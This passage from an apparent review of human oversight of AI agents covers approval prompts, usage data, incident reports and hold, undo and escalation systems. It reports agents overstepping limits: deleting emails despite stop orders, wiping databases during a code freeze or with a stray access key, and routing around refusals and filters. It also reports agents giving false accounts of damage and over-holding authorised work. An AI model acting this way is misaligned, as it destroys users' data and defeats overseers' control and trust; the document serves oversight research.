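Researchers have isolated the effect of information best, because Hossain and colleagues added it in steps and could compare two screens with the same facts. Even in that work, people with more information also spent more time. Attention is harder to study because most experiments infer it from the results. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements and heart rates but found no reliable sign that someone was about to miss a defect. The people who caught defects did spend a larger share of their time not typing, presumably reading or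 thinking.

No experiment in this section isolates the effect of a timed hold on an agent's action. That would require two groups that see the same prompts and information, one free to answer at once and the other forced to wait. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), which studies a different problem, compares an AI assistant that becomes available gradually as the user works on a task with one that becomes available after a similar time, whatever the user does. Researchers could test approval prompts in the same way, by making some people wait and others answer a question about the action.

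A forced wait might help, because people who click "approve" without reading would no longer get back to work sooner. But people may find something else to do during the wait. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions. Like Devin's countdown, it would let the action go ahead if the user had looked away.

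The missing experiment would not need an unusually large sample. With 1,053 testers split into two equal groups, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13.6% to 20% in the share of dangerous commands blocked. If a 30-second wait produced that rise, each person would spend 25 minutes waiting for every 50 prompts, and people would still approve four out of five dangerous commands.

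## Usage data and incident reports from deployed AI agents

Companies that run AI agents can partly observe how people supervise the agents outside experiments, because their servers record what agents and users do.

### How quickly agents act

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of whole Claude Code sessions and a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, both from late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending an email.

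A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in the autumn. The rise was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it.

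Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports that each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. If a 45-second turn contains ten actions, the agent acts every 4.5 seconds on average. People in Yan's experiment took eight seconds per prompt when they saw every action. At that rate, reviewing ten actions would take 80 seconds, nearly twice as long as the agent takes to carry them out.

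Few actions need that much attention, though. Only about 0.8% of the sampled tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones, which one person could review carefully. Holding only irreversible actions therefore looks practical, as long as somebody can identify them in advance.

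Reversing agents' actions may be harder than the figure suggests. Claude classified each tool call from the surrounding conversation and could not see the customer's wider systems, so it may not have known whether a deleted file had a backup. The sample also covers a single provider, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of it. Agents in banks or hospitals may take irreversible actions much more often. Some of the riskiest calls, however, were probably tests with nothing real at stake.

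Claude classified 73% of the calls as involving a person in some way. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as involving nobody, but that it sometimes counted people who weren't supervising anything. So 73% is an upper bound on the involvement visible in these records, but some customers may review results later, where Anthropic can't see it. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less often involved in the work that is hardest to check.

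### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

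Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. Beginners who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's own staff seem to have done well with less intervention. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models also improved over those months, so we can't tell how much the change in supervision contributed.

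The figures are also consistent with a decline in review. At an interruption rate of 9%, 91% of turns run uninterrupted, and a user who has turned off approvals may not be watching those turns at all. The reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, although this may include stopping some harmful actions. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

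The comparison also doesn't follow the same people as they gain experience. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much probably trusted it more than most from the start. To choose between the two interpretations, we would need to know how often experienced users stop a harmful action in time, and how often beginners stop one when asked to approve it. Anthropic doesn't report this.

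Claude Code also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This is roughly what the off-switch game predicts for an agent that is unsure what the user wants, although Anthropic also trains Claude to ask. In 35% of these stops the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in only 11% did it ask for approval before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

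### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of prompts. This doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts, because most proposed actions are harmless. If one action in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of all actions. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands, which is better evidence of inattention.

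Users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code submits for approval. A user may reject a plan just because she prefers another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. But it does show that users are willing to reject a proposed direction for the work, which they usually understand better than a single command. This gives some support to Baum and colleagues' idea of moving human decisions earlier.

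Many users switch off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off, and 62% of users have either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a general-purpose programming language such as Python. Such a rule may look narrow, but it lets the agent do almost anything without asking, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet.

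Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so actual review is probably somewhat less careful.

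Their answers give some support to Anthropic's more favourable interpretation. More than three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. People who focus on such requests could catch more harm than people who try to read everything, but they would still miss an action that looks routine, such as sending report.csv to the auditor in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

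Deadlines weaken review as well. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". Another complained about having to click something every ten seconds. Delay gives the House of Lords leverage because the government is in a hurry, but the user of a coding agent is both the overseer and the person in a hurry, so delay puts pressure on her to approve.

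When one route to a goal is blocked, agents often look for another, which is helpful if the user objected only to the first. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. He felt it had worked around his refusals, and he couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach.

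### A comparison that is not an experiment

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the actions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a database that a business was using, for example, counted as serious harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

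These percentages cover only sessions that the safety systems had flagged as suspicious, so they don't measure the risk of harm in an ordinary session. The systems may also have flagged sessions differently in the two modes. In a hypothetical example, if each mode had 10,000 sessions and 63 of those contained serious harm, the modes would be equally safe. But if the systems caught every harmful session while flagging 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, the same as Anthropic found.

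Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database might keep manual approval on because the work is dangerous, so manual sessions could contain more serious accidents even if the approvals prevented some. An experiment would assign the mode at random and count harm in all the sessions. Auto mode may well be safer, since the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested and agrees with the testers' results, but the flagged sessions are weaker evidence for this than their number suggests.

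At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of those actions were harmless. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if there are only a few such changes to check, but less sense if they arrive among dozens of routine prompts.

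### What 290 reports of file damage have in common

Incident reports can show how safeguards fail in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Most came from GitHub, where developers report faults in software. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing damage.

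The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions in advance, often by switching off prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do, and six cases involved both problems. For example, a prompt might ask permission to run a program called setup.py, which looks routine but could contain any instructions. Making users wait before answering would not help much unless they used the time to open the file. Many of the users who had switched off prompts would presumably switch off a hold too.

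The agent's own awareness of trouble was an even weaker safeguard. In 68% of the cases where the reports described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the damage and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. An escalation trigger that relies on the agent to notice a problem would therefore have missed most of these cases. Agents could also often get around command filters by using another tool to read or delete a file when the software blocked the first.

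People noticed the damage much more reliably. In the reports that include this information, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% not at all. But by then the action had already run, and 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved files that nobody could fully recover. If the owner of deleted files notices at once, a delay before the deletion becomes permanent could prevent the loss without anybody having to predict it. A delay can't undo the leak of a password, and leaks made up 17% of the attacks and harmful incidents.

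The 40% is compatible with the far lower 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample, because Anthropic sampled ordinary actions, while Zhong and colleagues collected cases that somebody thought worth reporting. People have little reason to report damage they quickly undid, and accidents that a safeguard prevented rarely become public. Anthropic mentions one from its own offices, in which the classifier flagged commands that would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of specialised AI chips. We can therefore use the 290 reports to learn how agents cause damage, but not how often they do so or how often oversight works.

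### The inbox

The Meta safety researcher who could not use her phone to stop her agent was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she asked the agent, OpenClaw, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation to make room, and in doing so it lost her instruction to wait.

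The agent started deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She told it not to at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capital letters, at 6:03. It kept going until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

Yue learned of the deletions while they were happening and understood them at once, so the condition that failed was the ability to change the action. Her instruction to wait was meant to work as a veto, but it existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in the email account enforced it. Her messages telling the agent to stop also depended on the agent to obey them, while shutting down the processes did not.

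She could therefore stop the agent, but needed a few minutes to do so. A limit on how many emails the agent could delete per minute would have given her that time, even if nobody had known in advance that the deletions were a mistake. The agent's commands referred to moving emails to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some of them.

Zhong and colleagues found the same fault in 28 of their reports, where the user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's context (the text it can take into account) when the software shortened a long session. Even a better model can't follow instructions that are missing from its context. The weeks of good results on the test inbox didn't reveal the fault, because it appeared only with a longer task.

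### The database behind a code freeze

In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, which runs a community for people who build software businesses. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, when nobody may change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

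Three of the conditions failed before the deletion. Nobody at SaaStr learned of the action in time, and nobody could have stopped it, since the freeze was only a request. SaaStr also misunderstood what the agent could reach, because it hadn't realised that the development version shared a database with the live product.

The remaining condition, that the harm is still reversible, held. The agent said it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. An overseer deciding whether an action is reversible therefore needs a source of information other than the agent that took it.

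Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring earlier versions and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is a more reliable fix, because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, even if it ignores an instruction.

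### The delay that covered only one route

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Crane, gives the founder's account. The agent was working on a test version of the software when a login problem blocked it. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access key it had found in an unrelated file.

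Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete databases. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The backups that PocketOS relied on disappeared too, and the most recent copy it could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

The first condition failed because nobody learned of the deletion until it had happened. Crane received no prompt, and no person could have reviewed the deletion in nine seconds. When he later asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version and had not checked. An agent's explanation of its own mistake may not be accurate, but if this one is, the agent would have classed the deletion as low-risk, and a rule that relied on the agent to escalate irreversible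 actions would also have failed.

Railway already had a suitable delay. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the data stayed recoverable for 48 hours. But the delay didn't cover the company's API, the route that programs use to send commands, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent used the API, as software normally does, and so bypassed the delay without trying to. The company knew about the gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee tells another customer that the 48 hours apply only to the website.

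Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that the delay now covers the API too. This would probably have prevented most of the harm to PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion and would have had almost 48 hours to undo it. The delay also has very little downside, since a program rarely needs deleted data to become unrecoverable at once. In the hold model, k is therefore close to zero, and a long hold is worthwhile even if harmful deletions are rare.

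The deletion still becomes permanent if nobody acts within the 48 hours. The agent deleted the database on a Friday, so a company that closed for the weekend might have come back on Monday too late to undo it. The delay also wouldn't help if the agent had changed the data and nobody had noticed for a week.

The harm turned out to be reversible, although Crane didn't know that for more than a day. Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups, and Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane confirmed this. By then, PocketOS had been disrupted for about 30 hours. Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would turn the delay into a veto, which would be safer when the owner is away, but customers with automated systems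 would have to approve every routine deletion by hand.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The US military used AI to help choose targets in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven system, built by Palantir, recommends targets but leaves the decision to people, so it isn't an AI agent, though it raises the same problem of speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, although teams presumably worked on targets in parallel and had prepared some of them earlier.

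Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. But former officials told O'Connor that the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up.

One strike on the first day hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's report of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, so the cause remains in dispute.

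*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. If that is right, the people who approved the strike did not understand what they were approving, whatever authority they had to refuse. An extra hour would have saved the school only if someone had used it to check the record against a recent image.

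## Tests of systems that hold, undo or escalate an agent's actions

Railway's 48-hour rule delays the permanent loss of data without delaying the agent, which can carry on as soon as it has given the command. Researchers have built several systems that use this idea, and their designs combine into a procedure like this:

1. Software sorts the proposed action by whether anybody could undo it, and treats an unfamiliar action as irreversible.
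2. If the action is reversible, the software saves a copy of what the action will change, confirms that the copy exists, and lets the agent go ahead.
3. If the action is irreversible, the software holds it. Meanwhile the agent works on steps that don't depend on it.
4. A reviewer sees what the action would do, and not just the command.
5. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to someone else, such as a colleague on call.
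6. If nobody answers before the hold ends, the default at expiry applies.

Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, usually on simulated tasks. Passing an unanswered request to a second person seems to be untested.

### When nobody answers

Suppose, with invented figures, that one held action in 100 is harmful and would lose $10,000. If the system approves requests that nobody answers, each one costs $100 on average. If it refuses them, it prevents the harm but also blocks the 99 harmless actions. Refusing is cheaper unless blocking a harmless action costs more than about $101 on average, which it might if the agent misses a deadline.

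If a saved copy reduces the loss from $10,000 to $50, proceeding costs only 50 cents per unanswered request, and refusing will usually cost more. So it makes sense to proceed on silence if somebody can undo the action cheaply, and to refuse otherwise. Zhong and colleagues' file system for agents, YoloFS, does roughly this. It lets an agent change files freely because the user can reverse the changes, but it refuses a request to read a protected file if the user doesn't answer in time.

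### Two thousand emails

Suppose an agent moves 2,000 emails to a bin that keeps them for 30 days. The agent doesn't have to wait, and the owner has a month to notice a mistake and restore what she needs.

Suppose the agent will send 2,000 emails all at once after a 30-second hold. The people in Yan's experiment who saw every action took eight seconds on each. At that pace, the owner could check three or four emails before they all went out, and checking every email would take about four and a half hours. She would have enough time if the emails were held one after another for 30 seconds each, but the agent would then take nearly 17 hours to send them.

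The bin therefore gives the owner 86,400 times as long without hindering the agent. It works only if the agent can't empty it and the owner notices the emails are gone within the month. There is no equivalent for sent emails, because the recipients may read them at once. But the agent could save them all as drafts until the owner approves them.

### Deciding what is reversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, from reading, which changes nothing, to actions that nobody can undo. An action counts as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

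They labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they classed 115 as irreversible. Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible is much lower, probably because agents use the harmless tools far more often. But the labels are hard to get right. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and nearly all the others were stricter.

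Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their rules would have required approval. They could identify the action that did the damage in 29 successful attacks. Their rules would have required approval before all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 under a simple rule that requires approval before every change. The improvement came entirely from treating visits to web pages as a way to leak data.

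Even in the runs without attacks, the rules would have triggered requests about 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or more than one in five. Saving a copy of files before the agent added to them would have removed just one of those requests, because very few of the actions added to files. It should remove a much larger share at a company whose agents mostly edit files.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that 90% of destructive tools run without any server-side confirmation, as Railway's API did. A hold on destructive actions therefore usually has to come from the software that runs the agent.

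### Saved copies and staged changes

YoloFS puts an agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the user's real files unchanged until the user accepts the changes. The agent can't accept them itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. One code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects. With YoloFS, it detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the damage, once because it treated overwritten settings as normal for an installation. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes, but no users took part, so we can't tell how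 many would have.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about equally often with YoloFS (99%) and without it (98%). With YoloFS, it needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, because it didn't need permission for changes that the user could still reject.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a separate AI model, the approver, to judge each command's effects before they become final. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives the approver a short report of what happened. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. In one case, a command that was supposed to update a database shrank it from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver blocked it, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the part it needed.

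Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command damaged files. Each task also had a safe version in which the same command ran harmless code.

| Who judges the command | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| The agent itself, using YoloFS | 35.3% | – |
| An AI approver that reads the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
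| The same approver, shown the effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver that read only the conversation prevented a lot of harm, but it also blocked most of the safe commands. Showing it the commands' effects solved this problem, and the median decision still took about three seconds. A hold of a few seconds can therefore be long enough if software has already gathered the evidence and an AI model reads it.

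The comparison is unfair to YoloFS because it leaves out the user's final review. Wu and colleagues also designed both Caper and these 102 tasks. On 682 tasks from another group, harm fell less, from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with Caper. A malicious program might also detect that it was running in a test environment and do its damage later.

Restoring a copy can itself cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files after an agent's edit, they also erased changes that someone else had made since. Merging the versions preserved changes to separate paragraphs, but a person still had to resolve overlapping edits. The longer people take to notice a mistake, the more later work they may lose by undoing it, so having a month to undo a change is less useful for a busy shared document than for a deleted email.

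### What undo cannot reach

Restoring an agent's files doesn't help once it has sent a password to a stranger. The owner can change the password, but can't take back anything already copied with it. Money is slightly easier to recover, because the recipient might return it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates actions that a later one can fully or partly offset from those that nothing can offset, such as sending an email, and requires explicit permission for the second kind. But a refund may not make up for a missed rent payment, and nothing can undo an injury caused by a robot.

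Most research on long-running agents offers no way to undo even reversible changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of them.

Harm that builds up over several small steps is harder to catch because each step may look harmless, as with the invoices hidden in report.csv. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for such cases. It records what the agent does, tracks which files contain material from which others, and checks the combined effect of the next action and earlier ones against the user's instructions. If it lacks the information to decide, it reports "unknown".

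The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and reported six as unknown. In a separate test, the researchers used it as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. One agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 attacks (43.3%) without the gate and in six (5.0%) with it. For a second agent, the number fell from 58 to seven. With the gate, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Without its memory of earlier steps, the monitor caught 16 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, compared with 69 when it had that memory.

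These results are impressive for a 24-millisecond check, but the agents used small AI models and the attacks came from only 24 templates. The monitor also needs a full record of what the agent does. With an incomplete one, it caught fewer violations and the gate blocked far more legitimate work.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice. If one action in 100 broke the rules and the monitor kept the same error rates, only about one block in seven would be justified. Hossain and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, sending the unknown cases to a person, who would see what evidence is missing. This would use a reviewer's limited time well if there weren't many unknowns.

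### Holding one action while the work continues

A hold wastes less time if the agent can do other work while it waits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the details of a risky action, asks for approval and lets the agent continue with other tasks. If the reviewer approves, the software runs exactly the action the reviewer saw. The paper proposes this part of the design but does not test it. The situation may also change before the action runs, so a payment somebody approves at noon may no longer be due at four.

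The agent may also misjudge which steps are independent. If it writes a report that assumes a held purchase will go through, it has to rewrite the report if the purchase is refused. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) addresses this by treating the whole task as a unit. The system holds back everything the agent tries to send out, checks the combined result, and releases it only if the whole sequence passes. In Dong's tests, the system had fewer irreversible failures but needed modestly more approvals and time.

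Agents that keep working during a hold could also increase the reviewer's workload. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which agents with more independent work may ask sooner, because they lose less by waiting. An agent that finds the answer itself while waiting can withdraw its question, which would offset some of the extra demand. But a company already short of reviewers could end up with a longer queue.

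### Returning to a person after repeated blocks

Claude Code's auto mode already uses a form of escalation. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and returns the decision to the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. If there is no interface for asking the user, the software ends the process, in effect treating the lack of an answer as a refusal.

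Harmless work should rarely trigger this. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent would take about 5,000 such actions before being wrongly blocked 20 times.

The rule gives less protection against an agent that keeps trying. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one of the first three would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one version of an action will probably block the next. Counting blocks can only catch an agent whose actions the classifier already recognises as dangerous. A firm limit on what the agent can reach is safer for an action that must never happen, such as deleting a company's only backup.

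Anthropic doesn't report how often sessions reach either limit or what users decide when they do.

### Whether agents ask at the right moments

An agent can also escalate on its own initiative. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten AI models on 156 short scenarios. For example, a user asks only for a clean-up, and the model has to choose between moving a file to the bin and deleting it permanently. The models went ahead in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the human annotators would have stopped, and held back in 19% to 29% of those where most annotators would have gone ahead.

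Some of these errors are matters of opinion. The annotators were three computer science students, and all three agreed on only about half of the scenarios. Every model asked the user less often when it had to do a task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action, and this finding depends less on the annotators' opinions. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who tests an agent by asking what it would do may therefore greatly overestimate how often it will consult the user.

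When models only judge actions, they may be too cautious. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), they wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

Agents are also poor at asking for missing facts. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential information from 300 programming and database tasks. Four leading models from early 2026 asked about only 14% to 61% of the gaps, and 26% to 57% of their questions were relevant. Newer models may do better. Training a smaller model to ask good questions improved both its questions and its results.

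In principle, the right moment depends on two costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should ask when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of a mistake)

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure, and if a mistake is 100 times as bad, whenever it is less than 99% sure. In tests, some models tended to act when they were barely more than 50% likely to be right, while others usually asked even when they were more than 90% likely to be right. A model's size didn't predict which it would do. Most models also overestimated their own accuracy, so they would ask too rarely even if they applied the rule correctly.

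Clear rules help a great deal. When Pochampally gave three of the models written rules about when to ask, they followed them almost perfectly. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) had agents in a supply-chain system check such rules before each important action, which added 0.65 seconds on average. The agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, and all 19 of their escalations were justified. But in one of ten attempts to place a $45,000 order, the agent didn't escalate to a manager, although the rules required approval for anything over $10,000. A software check on the amount would have prevented the agent from reasoning its way around the rule.

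A pause just before the final step can also make the agent itself reconsider. *SEAM* (2026) stopped agents at the page where they were about to confirm something and asked them to answer "submit" or "stop". Harmful confirmations fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, and the agents completed nearly as many harmless tasks as before. The question worked best when the warning sign was on the current page, and made almost no difference when the agent had read it in an email several steps earlier. A hold may therefore work better if it also reminds the agent of the user's instructions and any earlier warnings.

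### The case for deliberate pacing

In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) argue for slowing agents down at chosen points even when nothing irreversible is about to happen. Their example is an agent that chooses a software component and then builds and tests a large part of a program around it. A developer who reviews the finished program can still reject the choice, but that may mean redoing much of the work, which gives her a strong reason to accept it.

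They acknowledge the objection that developers could watch the agent as it works or review the results later, without slowing it down. Interrupting too early can also be a waste, because the developer may not yet know enough to decide.

The objection is convincing when a mistake is easy to undo, as with the emails in the bin, and it fails when the action is irreversible. When a mistake can be fixed but takes work, the answer depends on how much time a pause would save. Suppose one design choice in ten is wrong and takes six hours to rework if the developer finds the problem later. A pause before each choice could save at most 36 minutes on average, so a 15-minute pause is worthwhile only if she would catch at least 42% of the wrong choices. Claude Code's users often reject its plans, but nobody has measured how many of the wrong plans they catch.

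Reichel and colleagues don't yet have evidence that pacing works better. They base their argument on 20 earlier sources about slow software development. Most of these sources assume that people write the code themselves and so have time to think while they type. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare pauses before important decisions with continuous monitoring and with later review, measuring what developers notice and how much work they have to redo.

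## Pauses and stop powers in AI law and at AI laboratories

No one has yet run the comparison of pauses, monitoring and later review that Reichel and colleagues plan, so lawmakers and AI companies have had to choose between them without it. They have mostly chosen stop buttons and early access to information, and hardly any of their rules require an agent to wait before acting.

### What Article 14 requires

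Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

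Article 14 therefore requires a power to stop the system but no delay. A developer could fit a stop button to an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, but nobody would have time to press it. A regulator could object that such oversight isn't effective, but the Article doesn't specify how much time an overseer needs, only that the measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

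The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately checked and confirmed it, which gives the checkers a veto rather than a power to delay. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, and those are probably the main uses of such systems.

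None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues note that EU governments agreed in June 2026 to postpone the two start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Whether the law fits agents

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, note that the EU AI Act never defines an agent. They think the omission was deliberate, meant to keep the rules applicable as technology changes. An agent easily meets the Act's definition of an AI system, and the duties that apply depend on what it does. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, a coding agent usually isn't, and a customer service agent is high-risk only if it feeds into something like a credit decision.

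On that reading, Article 14 would not have covered the agents that deleted SaaStr's and PocketOS's databases, even if the companies had been in Europe and the duties had been in force. The Act classifies systems by the risk their intended use poses to rights and safety, but the damage in those cases depended on what the agents could access.

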